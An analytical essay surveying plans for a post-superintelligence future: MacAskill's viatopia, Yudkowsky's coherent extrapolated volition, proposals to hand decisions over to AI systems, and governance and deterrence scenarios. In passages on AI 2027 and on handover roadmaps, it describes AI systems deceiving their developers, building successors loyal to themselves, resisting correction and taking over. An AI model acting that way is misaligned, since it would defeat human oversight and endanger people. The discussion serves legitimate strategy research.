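Calling viatopia a waystation "on track" for a nearly ideal future leaves open how good its prospects must be. A footnote to Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of MacAskill's essay, defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means so good that a highly intelligent, well-informed observer today would see only one chance in 10,000 of anything better. An outcome includes a society's whole history, so people who think a dictator's seizure of power would spoil even a happy ending can count it against the outcome.

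Oddly, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90% and a 40% chance of extinction meets the threshold, with an expected value of 54%, while a peaceful society certain to reach a future worth 40% does not. For people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale, MacAskill offers another definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This is closer to what most people would mean by being on track, and the first society would fail it.

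Officials cannot directly observe a society's expected value, so MacAskill also lists features that a viatopia might have. His list of societal primary goods includes abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and a low risk of catastrophe. He compares these goods to a good education, which helps a teenager who has not yet chosen a career.

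A rich and orderly tyranny could have all five. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society steer towards good outcomes:

- a wide range of futures remains possible
- people are able and motivated to reflect on their values
- public debate lets better arguments win over time
- decision-making helps people achieve what they value
- these arrangements are stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

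He contrasts this with two other ways of choosing. A utopian might decide that one moral theory is correct, build an AI that follows it and hand over control. A protopian, the futurist Kevin Kelly's term for someone who favors piecemeal reform, might want AI as soon as possible for the cures it could bring. Someone who aims for viatopia would refuse to hand over control, and would accept slower cures if speed made a permanent mistake more likely.

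MacAskill's argument against piecemeal reform depends on both the number of problems and their consequences. Suppose a government faces mass layoffs, an engineered virus, a contract to automate its army, and a campaign for the rights of AI systems, all in one year. A reformer who starts with the most urgent problems would deal with the virus and the layoffs. The army contract harms nobody yet, but it might be the only decision that later governments cannot revisit. In slower times, a reformer could leave it for next year and correct any mistake afterwards. MacAskill expects that during the transition, commercial and geopolitical competition will settle whatever governments neglect.

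In February 2026, Rob Wiblin interviewed MacAskill for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Wiblin pointed out that a piecemeal reformer who thinks AI may soon kill everyone can treat that as an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that such risks are harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives no reason to rank one of them above a visible evil such as poverty. Wiblin is partly right, because a reformer can compare expected deaths without a theory of the future. But comparing expected deaths would not help with the army contract if the danger is a bloodless dictatorship.

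Speed is also a problem for viatopia. A government can start putting expiry dates on contracts this year, but developing a public culture in which better arguments win could take generations. Planners who expect superintelligence by 2030 can probably achieve only part of MacAskill's list before it arrives.

Wiblin also asked whether the idea is vacuous, because it seems to recommend reaching a good place by first reaching a place from which one can get there. MacAskill conceded that it is a framework for organising thought, but he thinks it leads to advice some people will dislike. Many people who worry about extinction would like one or very few powerful actors to guide humanity through the dangerous period. MacAskill wants power to stay widely distributed, because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views. People who reach absolute power also tend to be worse than average, and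 once there they no longer have equals who would argue with them.

He has been less definite about other features. A full account would have to cover whether AI systems and future generations have any power, when society makes its biggest decisions, and whether it makes them by voting or through markets. In the essay, he promised sequels on what viatopia would look like in practice. His Forethought author page, *William MacAskill*, lists articles from the following months on related subjects, including the character of AI systems, moral public goods and population ethics, but the interview remains the fuller account of viatopia itself.

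In it he distinguishes three ways a society could reach a near-best future. If good futures are easy to reach, almost any decent society will get there and viatopia hardly matters. If they are hard to reach, most people with power might come to agree on the right values, or a minority with the right values might bargain with everyone else. He thinks bargaining is the most promising. For instance, some people may care most about preserving life on Earth, and others about creating as many happy lives as possible. If the first group looks after the Earth and the second settles distant stars, each could get nearly everything it wants. But two groups that both want to fill the stars and have different ideas of happiness would have much less to trade.

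### Whether safety can come before the hard choices

Ord and MacAskill both put the hardest moral decisions after safety, but making the world safe may require making some of those decisions first. Suppose superintelligence lets any modest laboratory build a weapon that kills everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the remedy could be a singleton, intensive global surveillance, or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. Before any long reflection could begin, somebody would have to decide who runs the surveillance, what it may look for and who can overrule the people in charge. Those are questions about liberty and authority that people were supposed to settle during the reflection. A regime able to protect the reflection would also have the power to ignore its conclusions.

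Other choices cannot wait, even without an emergency. If a company creates digital minds that may be sentient, it has to treat them in some way from the first day, and if their status is left open, the owner in practice decides. Space raises a similar problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that the first settlers could claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. Governments could forbid settlement until people have decided how to share those resources, but they would need the power to stop everyone with a suitable rocket.

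The dispute over concentrated power has the same structure. Suppose a single dominant actor would give humanity a 90% chance of survival and, if it survives, a future worth 10%, for an expected value of 9%. Widely distributed power might offer a 70% chance of survival and a future worth 20%, for an expected value of 14%. If that future were worth only 12%, the expected value would be 8.4%, and the dominant actor would be the better choice. Planners would therefore have to estimate the value of different futures to choose a route to safety, though they had hoped to do this later.

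A defender of the sequence can reply that the circle is only partial. Planners need some moral judgements at the start, but they can rely on ones that hardly anyone would give up after reflection, such as that extinction and permanent tyranny are terrible. They can then choose the measures that settle the least. MacAskill's recommendations in *Better Futures* include explicitly temporary commitments. A five-year ban on claiming asteroids, for example, requires far less moral theory than a permanent system of property in space.

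The other reply is that a society can agree on a procedure before it agrees on results. MacAskill approves of Wiblin's comparison with the American Constitutional Convention, where, as he recalls, about forty people argued for three months and fixed a method of government that let later generations experiment. But the delegates also settled matters of substance. They stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and they counted three fifths of the enslaved population when dividing House seats among the states. Americans used the amendment procedure to abolish slavery only after a civil war. Digital minds may be unrepresented when humans write the rules for the transition, as enslaved people were at the convention.

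Both replies work best if danger grows slowly enough for mild measures to contain it. If doomsday weapons were cheap, planners might have to choose a regime first and hope that it permits reflection afterwards. Designing emergency powers would then be part of choosing the destination, and planners should examine that design as carefully as the rest of that choice.

### Deciding when reflection is over

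Ord would let people act before they have answered every question, so the long reflection doesn't need a single end date. But for each irreversible step, someone still has to judge whether people have thought enough.

Even a simple rule for when to stop reflecting is hard to apply. Suppose the future is now worth 50% of the best feasible one, and each further century of reflection carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Another century is worthwhile if it would raise the future's value for those who survive above 50/0.99, or about 50.5%. By this rule, people could keep reflecting for a very long time. But the estimate of how much more they would learn depends on the moral questions under dispute, and a group that is winning the argument will tend to think everyone has learned enough. A majority vote would let that group end the debate while it is ahead, and requiring unanimity would let a single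 holdout delay everyone or demand payment for agreeing.

More time to reflect may not produce agreement. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that after ideal reflection, large parts of humanity might converge, or all eight billion people might still hold quite different views. Some people would refuse to take part in this reflection. A religious believer may see serious doubt as a danger to faith, and future technology could let people alter their own minds so that they never feel doubt.

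This is partly why MacAskill prefers bargaining to convergence. If groups can act on different answers in different places, nobody has to declare one correct. He mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities pursue their own ideals and members are free to leave, as one possible form of viatopia. But bargaining also invites extortion, which he calls his biggest worry about distributed power. If people will pay to prevent suffering, someone can threaten to cause it to get the money. Society would need rules against extortion before the bargaining began, and nobody has yet worked out rules that stop it without also preventing useful trades.

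A commenter on MacAskill's essay wondered whether society should remain a viatopia forever and never give a final answer. Society would then never have to end its reflection, but the waystation would become the end state. Planners would have to show that people could live well in it indefinitely, and that the good society could achieve without committing to a final answer is worth more than what it would give up.

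### Drift and hardening

A waystation can also change while people are still thinking. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant argued that people will modify themselves and their descendants, and that beliefs will spread because they help their holders compete. The participant expects future people to be so unlike us that the future has no positive or negative value on average. That conclusion is too strong, because reflection is supposed to change people's minds. But it is hard to distinguish changes caused by better arguments from changes caused by selection. If communities that forbid doubt have more children, or make more digital copies of their members, dogmatism will spread without persuading anyone. MacAskill's list includes institutions in which better arguments win, but it does not describe any that could resist this pressure.

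Planners can guard against drift by making the arrangements harder to change, as MacAskill recommends in his fifth steering condition, but the arrangements may then remain after they are no longer needed. Robert Peel reintroduced income tax in Britain in 1842 and presented it as a temporary measure for three years. It is still legally temporary, and Parliament renews it every year. A tax can persist without endangering anyone's freedom, but a world inspectorate with the only advanced AI systems would have much more power over the people voting on its renewal. An expiry date would protect them only if someone outside the inspectorate could enforce it, which is another reason to have several providers of military AI and several branches of government overseeing them. However, so many independent bodies may respond slowly in an emergency.

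Charbel Raphael, in a reply to MacAskill, would combine viatopia with the approaches it was meant to replace. Small and medium-sized societies would try their own positive visions, a separate budget would pay for solving urgent problems, and viatopia would serve as a shared culture. The local experiments could help with both dangers, since people who can compare societies and move between them are more likely to notice when their own has gone wrong. Raphael thinks the shared culture is the hard part, because common values usually come from history rather than design. He cites the UN Charter as evidence that countries can agree on a direction without becoming alike. The Charter is also an example of hardening, because in 1945 it gave five countries permanent Security Council seats and a veto, and no amendment can take effect unless all five ratify it.

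A shorter waystation would leave less time for either problem. MacAskill no longer thinks a waystation has to last long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a few years. People would then need good reasons to trust the systems that did the thinking.

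## Leaving the choice of destination to AI systems

If superintelligence could do centuries of reflection in a few years, planners might not need to describe the destination. They could describe a procedure for finding it and let AI systems carry it out. People who write plans for AI companies now rely on parts of this idea, but its best-known version is more than twenty years old.

### Working out what people would want

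In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and he wanted a superintelligence to act on the volition of humankind.

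Correcting for missing facts is the easiest part of the AI's task. It would also work out what people would want if they thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

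The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree, which is what "coherent" means here. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Three things make the AI more hesitant:

- spread, when it cannot predict which of several things a person would want
- muddle, when the person's wishes contradict each other
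- distance, when the person today would struggle to understand the result.

All three count more heavily against making something happen than against preventing it. Yudkowsky supposes an 80% chance that our distant, wiser selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the predictions are too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

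Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this within two days and left both versions in the paper. He decided that he had described a pleasant world to live in, when he wanted a starting process whose purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". Humanity's volition might replace that process with a constitution, a legislature or a different AI. Rules that require broad agreement could make the first design too hard to replace, because dropping them would also require broad agreement. He therefore removed them from the required design and would allow them back only if they did not interfere with the process. The revised proposal prescribes less about the eventual world, but it also loses some of the caution that made the original attractive.

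Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the idea for a project's second advanced AI at the earliest. The first should do some limited task that removes the immediate danger. Much of the idea's appeal is that people could agree on the procedure beforehand. Similarly, two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to settle it by experiment, and will find this easier before they see the result.

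In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made the general case for what he called indirect normativity, specifying a way to find the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. Like MacAskill, he thought that today's moral beliefs probably contain serious errors, and that a superintelligence would be better able to find them. Yudkowsky's proposal is one form of indirect normativity. Another is to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, but Bostrom worried that this could be very bad for humans, for instance if morality turned out to require converting all available matter into pleasure. A compromise is to let the AI do only what is morally permissible, and choose among the permissible actions by what humanity's volition would prefer.

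These instructions could produce very different worlds, so a planner who picks one instruction has already made a choice about the destination, even if nobody can yet describe it. Bostrom thought the first design did not have to be perfect, because a superintelligence with sound fundamentals could fix the remaining flaws. Recent plans rely heavily on a similar hope.

### Handover in plans for AI companies

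Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) advises an imaginary AI company, Magma, and sets out the outcomes it should aim for before describing what it should do. In one outcome, Magma has AI systems that it can trust and that are better at safety research than its own staff, who can then leave the rest of the work to them. In another, developers coordinate a long pause. If Magma can reach neither, it may have to destroy itself as a competitor. Magma succeeds in the first outcome if its researchers have good successors, so Clymer does not need to describe the society that those successors will help to create.

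In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe such a handover in more detail. AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. But humans would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. This handover is narrower than Yudkowsky's, since it is meant to get people safely to the point where they can choose.

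The AI Futures Project's alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen in 2026 as a supplement to Plan A, says when a company should do this. They assume a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. The company should stop making its systems more capable when they could take over AI research and safety research, and spend most of its lead on making them trustworthy. It should hand over only if the systems

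- are not secretly working against it, which would also make its tests worthless
- follow instructions from the proper human authority and do not resist correction
- are good at strategy and at conceptual research that is hard to check
- will still have some of the lead left to use.

These conditions are less strict than they look, because Greenblatt and Stastny expect a rushed company to hand over to AI systems once that seems better than the alternatives. They warn that handing over at that point could be extremely risky if time is running out. The roadmap is a rough draft for a company with few good options, and it concedes that the most likely result is arguably that AI systems take over against human wishes.

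The hope is that an adequate first system will build a better one. Redwood Research calls the range of adequate starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". Suppose, as a made-up example, that a system which gets a share *e* of its important judgements wrong builds a successor that gets 5*e*² of them wrong. If the first system is wrong 10% of the time, its successors are wrong 5%, 1.25% and then less than 0.1% of the time. If the first is wrong 25% of the time, its successors are wrong 31% and then 49% of the time, and the one after that is wrong about everything. Successors improve only if the first system is wrong less than 20% of the time. A real company would not know its threshold, and Greenblatt and Stastny are only fairly confident that anything like the basin exists. Getting a good start is the hard part, but they guess that systems with one would have a better than 90% chance of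 managing the remaining risks with about a month's lead.

### Whose wishes count, and how to combine them

Any of these procedures needs an initial list of whom the AI should listen to. Yudkowsky would begin with every human alive, and let their combined volition decide whether to include chimpanzees. Redwood Research's systems would answer to some group of people, or to an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government. Humanity as a whole could easily want a different future than the people running a federal agency would.

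The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further and would eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones. He thinks a promising way to do this is to give digital minds political rights and let them outvote humans as their numbers grow. He regards this as ordinary liberalism applied to new citizens, and argues that keeping power from them would disenfranchise far more beings. His argument depends on those minds being conscious, or at least having interests that matter, and a planner would have to judge whether they do before giving them the vote.

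Yudkowsky admits that a process based on everyone's wishes could harm some people. If 80% of humanity remained selfish even after their wishes were extrapolated, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting process, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. But leaving rights out also risks harm to the people who most need their protection.

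Moral theories can disagree just as badly. Suppose the same resources could support either 100 billion lives with a welfare of 1 each or 10 billion lives with a welfare of 8 each. A totalist, who adds up everyone's welfare, prefers the larger population by 100 to 80. Someone who thinks a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds 2 will subtract 2 from each life's welfare before adding. The larger population then scores −100 and the smaller one 60, so this view ranks the larger population below an empty world. If there are moral facts, Bentham's Bulldog wants AI systems to find and act on them. Otherwise, he wants a compromise that represents each theory in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after reflection.

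The rules of such a compromise matter a great deal. Bostrom once proposed a parliament of moral theories in which delegates bargain, and each compares a deal with what would happen if a randomly chosen delegate became dictator. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this, according to a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1% of the delegates sincerely want to create hell for everybody else, and the other delegates value the best future at 1 and that hell at −100. With a random dictator, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. A future worth nothing to them is slightly better, so they would rationally give the 1% all the resources in return for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random-dictator rule. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to carry out his proposal.

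An AI could also look for flaws like this one, but it would need some standard for calling the result a flaw, and people have to supply at least the beginnings of that standard.

### Capable before competent in philosophy

AI systems may become able to run laboratories and armies before they can judge what those should be for. Developers can train a system to write code by checking whether the code works, but they have no comparable check for moral philosophy, and the roadmap warns that AI systems tend to be good at producing text that only looks like valid philosophy. Safety research may also fall behind because it has some of the same difficulty. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that the speedup in safety research equals the speedup in AI research raised to the power 0.6, so if AI research ran 15 times as fast, safety research would run only about five times as fast.

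An AI system's accuracy in other fields would not be enough to show that it can choose the right destination. Lange (2025) asks when people should defer to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts, and warns that blind deference could mean relying on hidden errors. Doctors can at least compare a diagnosis with what later happens to the patient, but there is no comparable way to check an answer in population ethics.

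Bentham's Bulldog replies that people should wait for better evidence. Before a handover, he wants AI systems to be aligned, coherent, highly intelligent, good at philosophy, willing to change their values for good reasons, and tested on lower-stakes work such as running a company. Professional philosophers could judge whether the systems are better than the best humans. He also expects a competent system to hold some moral views that no human holds. Philosophers would then have to tell a discovery from a clever mistake, which they already find hard with each other's work.

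The roadmap suggests testing AI systems on questions with known answers. Developers could withhold an idea from a system's training and see whether it rediscovers the idea, or give it only what people knew in 2005 and judge its strategic advice with hindsight. These would be useful tests of reasoning but weaker evidence about ethics, because the same skills would have to carry over to questions that have no agreed answers. But human leaders have never passed such a test, and Bentham's Bulldog can fairly ask why anyone should trust them more. That reply is strongest if a bad human decision would be as permanent as a bad handover to AI.

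Another reply is to hand over less. If humans keep deciding questions of value, as Greenblatt and Stastny propose, the AI systems don't have to be great moral philosophers. But strategic choices involve values too. The roadmap lists several ways AI systems could end the danger from competing developers after a handover. They could share a cheap method of making AI safe, stay ahead of everyone, persuade governments to regulate, or sabotage the competition, which in the extreme case could mean that the company takes over the world. Sharing the method would leave many developers with power, while a takeover would leave only one, so a company that hands over only strategy could still let its AI systems choose who rules.

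More time would help, if anyone can get it, but the company in the roadmap has only months. Plan A, which has governments hand over their powers in 2040, would let its pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### Whether anyone could take it back

Yudkowsky would let the programmers shut the process down but not steer it. They could also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Judging would be very difficult, because a good future might still look appalling. Many Americans in 1800 would have rejected the America of 2000, and Yudkowsky suspects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the judge said no, Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three attempts in all, since with more they could keep trying until they got a future that suited them. After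 the final yes, they would have no special role and could not stop the process.

One objection is that a handover is itself an end state. Once people can no longer reverse it, AI systems will keep making the decisions, even if everything else about society keeps changing. Planners who declined to describe the destination would then have fixed at least one feature of it, perhaps the most important one.

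Yudkowsky answers that the process can end itself. If people's extrapolated wishes were against it, the AI would replace itself or shut down, and as people grew wiser, their direct votes would gradually take over. This is a good answer if the AI works as intended, but an AI that has misunderstood what people want may also misjudge whether they want it to stop.

Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to AI systems with representative democracy, in which voters already leave most decisions to others. But voters can remove their representatives. His comparison with future generations is better, because every generation loses power to its successors and cannot take it back. Few people consider that a catastrophe or would prefer to lock in today's values. But children take about twenty years to grow up, and adults can influence them during that time. AI systems could take over much faster, and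 with values that nobody fully understands.

Greenblatt and Stastny try to keep the handover reversible by having AI systems remain open to human correction. They also think people can start by deferring to the systems on only some tasks. But they expect human work to become uncompetitive quickly. If the systems think 30 times as fast as people, a committee that meets once a month will have two and a half years of their work to review at every meeting. The committee could still say no, but to choose something else, it would need people who understood the alternatives and could carry them out without the systems it had just overruled.

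Bentham's Bulldog would protect humans with a bargain like MacAskill's division between the Earth and the distant stars. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AI systems would use the rest for whatever turned out to matter most morally. But this bargain already describes part of the final society, including its borders, and humans would have little power to enforce those borders against AI systems that controlled almost everything else.

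## AI scenarios and the states in which they stop

Plans for a handover assume a particular situation, such as a careful company with a few months' lead. Whether any company will be in that situation depends on earlier events, which some planners study by writing exploratory scenarios. Unlike a backcast, which starts from a future that somebody wants, an exploratory scenario starts from the present and follows events forward, possibly to an outcome its writers dislike.

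### How the stories are made

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wrote a set of scenarios for policymakers, *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, and published its method. The content dates from April 2025. The team listed 25 drivers, meaning developments that could change important decisions about AI, and kept nine that were roughly independent. For instance, it dropped public backlash because that would act mainly through other drivers, such as a treaty, and job losses because they would mostly follow from what AI systems can do.

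Each remaining driver is either yes or no. "Automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast. "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement" is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the most powerful or risky models.

Nine yes-or-no drivers give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team narrowed the list by looking for pairs and triples of values that made no sense together or did not matter for policy, instead of reading through every combination. Each pair it ruled out removed a quarter of the list. For example, it ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would not treat AI as that kind of security priority without such automation. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical stories.

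The team wrote each story year by year. Stories that begin alike share their text up to a branch point, the event that separates them. In CFG's Diplomacy and Arms Race stories, for example, the automation of AI research follows the same course until 2027. Then a serious AI incident slows progress in one, and a state-backed training run produces a leap in the other.

Twenty experts commented on the drafts, and their comments changed how some of the scenarios end. The Arms Race scenario originally assumed that escalating competition would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might instead settle into a long, measured rivalry, so CFG wrote both endings. CFG gave no probabilities for the scenarios because it wanted officials to take each possibility seriously.

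The method makes writers state their assumptions, and it produces combinations that a single author might never think of. But the resulting scenarios don't cover every state society could end up in. CFG left out worlds in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for preparing officials for trouble, but a planner looking for acceptable end states would want to examine the kind of world CFG excluded.

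### What the last page leaves out

Every scenario stops at a horizon year. The drivers record whether something happened but not how long it lasted, so a treaty that collapses after three years counts the same as one that holds for a century.

Suppose that two stories each reach a treaty in 2029 and stop in 2032. The treaty has a 1% chance of collapsing each year in the first story and a 5% chance in the second. Its chance of surviving to 2032 is 97% in the first and 86% in the second, so both stories could plausibly end with the treaty in force. Its chance of surviving to 2050 is 81% in the first and 34% in the second. The stories could therefore have identical endings even though the first treaty is fairly durable and the second will probably collapse by 2050.

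CFG estimated training compute and research automation for every scenario, but it derived the estimates from the stories and calls them quantitative descriptions. They show what a story implies about computing power but can't show whether its final state would last, because the writers had already decided that.

CFG warns that one of the endings, Unstable Pause, may come to resemble its Arms Race or Takeoff stories as competition pushes developers back towards building larger models. In the related ending, Licensed Utopia, progress stays slow and controlled. This raises the question of what would keep the same competition from breaking the licensing system ten years later.

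A defender of scenarios could say that they shouldn't be expected to describe a destination. A scenario that runs to 2032 can prepare officials for decisions they will soon face, while one that ran to 2100 would be mostly invention. This is a fair defence of a short horizon, as long as readers do not mistake the last state for a destination. Writers could also add a page after the ending in which they review the drivers and consider which would change next if nobody intervened.

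### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known exploratory scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, fifteen months before Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors wrote it one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, without aiming for a particular ending. The scenario ended in catastrophe, and they then added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

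In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By autumn 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and the staff find evidence that it has been deceiving them. A whistleblower tells the press. The story branches when a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor only months behind.

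In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people, and the successor wins the government's trust. Once robots can run the economy without humans, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in outside safety researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and has the company build systems whose reasoning people can read. These systems eventually lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. By 2030 the United States has made a deal with China, China has become a democracy, and people are beginning to settle space.

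Extinction is permanent, so it takes little argument to show that the race ending would last. Critics instead have to dispute how the scenario reaches extinction, for example by denying that an AI could deceive its developers for so long.

The slowdown ending is much less secure. It stops with a superintelligence that takes orders from a small group, and a free society would survive only if neither they nor their successors ever used it to make themselves permanent rulers. If the chance of such a power grab were 2% a year, a free society would have about a 55% chance of surviving the first 30 years. In the story the group behaves well up to 2030, but that doesn't show that the arrangement is stable. *AI 2027* is presented as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and it explicitly does not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown branch.

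The story is specific enough to check. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. The quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that 65% pace, the committee's October 2027 decision would come in early 2029. But the group's latest forecasts give earlier dates, close to those in the original story again.

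These grades apply to the opening that both endings share. Even if *AI 2027* is right about every benchmark, it could still be wrong about the committee. Events in 2025 also provide no evidence about whether the order it describes in 2030 would last until 2040.

### Four responses by governments

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) describes four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. It considers what each would need, what makes it unstable and what a successful end state would be. Barnett and Scher were members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since its early years.

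| Scenario | What it needs | What could break it | How it could end well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Support from the main powers, and a way to find and monitor AI chips | Cheaper training methods, secret projects, changes of government | AI development resumes when people have "justified confidence" that it will not cause a catastrophe |
| US national project | A lasting American lead, strong security, and AI that does what its developers intend | War, sabotage, theft, misaligned AI, a power grab | A stable world order in which people can reflect on humanity's future |
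| Light touch | Alignment that turns out to be easy, and defences that keep up with new weapons | Terrorists obtain capable models, companies race, or governments take over as AI becomes a military matter | American dominance, sufficient defences, or a verified international agreement |
| Threat of sabotage | Rivals who can see and disrupt each other's projects in time | Hidden or well-protected projects, and quicker ways of building dangerous AI | It becomes an off switch |

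Barnett and Scher strongly favour the halt. They rate its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low, and its risk of locking in a bad regime as medium. They rate the national project as high risk in every category except misuse. These ratings are their own judgements, and a reader who expects alignment to be easy would rate the scenarios differently.

An off switch is the ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, through laws, institutions and technical controls. A halt is the decision to use it. The distinction is useful politically because a government that sees no need to stop today may still want to be able to. Barnett and Scher think the hardest part is persuading the people in power to build the switch.

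They divide the halt into stages. Governments may first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, and the United States might begin it alone if it had a big enough lead. That pause would give governments time to set up a worldwide moratorium, which could last for years, decades or centuries.

The national project resembles what supporters of an American race for superintelligence have in mind. The US government would take control of AI development, try to build superintelligence first, and use it to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail, including an insufficient lead, war and misaligned AI. If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would avoid all seven about 48% of the time. At 80%, the figure falls to about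 21%. The real chances are surely not independent, since a larger lead would allow more caution, but the project still needs many things to go right.

Barnett and Scher think that one ultimate goal of a successful project should be to stabilise the world and allow careful reflection, which is close to Ord's proposal. But they list "What does the end state look like?" as a question for the future and mark it as not yet concrete. They also list the question of how the world could reach a state with no significant yearly risk of extinction. Such a low risk is a real test of whether a state would persist, but they do not answer the question. They suggest that a successful project could leave future superintelligent systems to decide how little interference in other countries would keep the world stable, in which case a race for national control would lead to a partial handover.

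In the light-touch scenario, private companies develop AI and governments mostly leave them alone, which is how Barnett and Scher saw the world in 2025. One advantage is that this alarms China less than a military project would. They know of no satisfactory account of how it could continue without a major risk of extinction, so they sketch some endings themselves. In one, private companies give the United States the same dominance that the national project seeks. In another, defensive technology becomes good enough that hostile AI no longer matters. They doubt defenses will become that good, because they expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be far easier to make than to defend against.

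Barnett and Scher's last ending for light touch shows how easily a story can stop too soon. The United States and China agree to let each other monitor their AI projects, and slowly build more capable systems under that supervision. A writer who stopped a year before the end could have called this a success, but the two countries eventually build superintelligence, and Barnett and Scher admit that it is "very unclear how this ends."

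They hope that governments in any of the other three scenarios will move towards a halt if the danger becomes clear. The halt is therefore the waystation for the whole scheme, but they list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They leave most decisions about what to do during the halt to the people living through it, though they suggest an international research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

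### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also reach a halt without agreeing to one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and because every country expects this, none dares to try.

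Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would have a reason to intervene whether a country's superintelligence project succeeded or failed. The others would be at the country's mercy if it controlled the superintelligence, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Rivals could begin with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI powers are already close to this position.

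Deterrence works only if countries can discover and stop a forbidden project in less than its breakout time, which is how long the project needs to succeed. Suppose spies need four months to find a project and saboteurs need another two to stop it. They can stop a project that takes a year, but not if better software cuts the breakout time to five months. A country that expected this change might attack early, while it still could. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

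Barnett and Scher also see a problem with security, because AI companies would have to protect their models well enough to keep terrorists out, but not so well that rival governments could no longer see or disrupt them. Sabotage may eventually stop working, since the target can learn from each attack which weakness to repair.

Governments can make deterrence more stable by allowing inspections, which shorten the time to detection, or by dismantling data centres, which lengthens the breakout time. Both have precedents. The Open Skies treaty let countries fly over each other's territory to monitor military activity, and the great powers destroyed some of their own warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But as Barnett and Scher point out, rivals who inspect each other's AI projects and can shut them down have built something very like an off switch.

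Hendrycks and colleagues call the deterrence regime only "potentially stable". In their executive summary, states would maintain it through clear rules about escalation, AI facilities far from cities and more openness about data centres. Meanwhile, governments would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies, which should open the way to "unprecedented prosperity". The summary describes how to live under deterrence but gives no condition for leaving it. Two rivals deterred from seeking dominance by the threat of sabotage would still have to work out what they need to know before they could safely build a superintelligence together.

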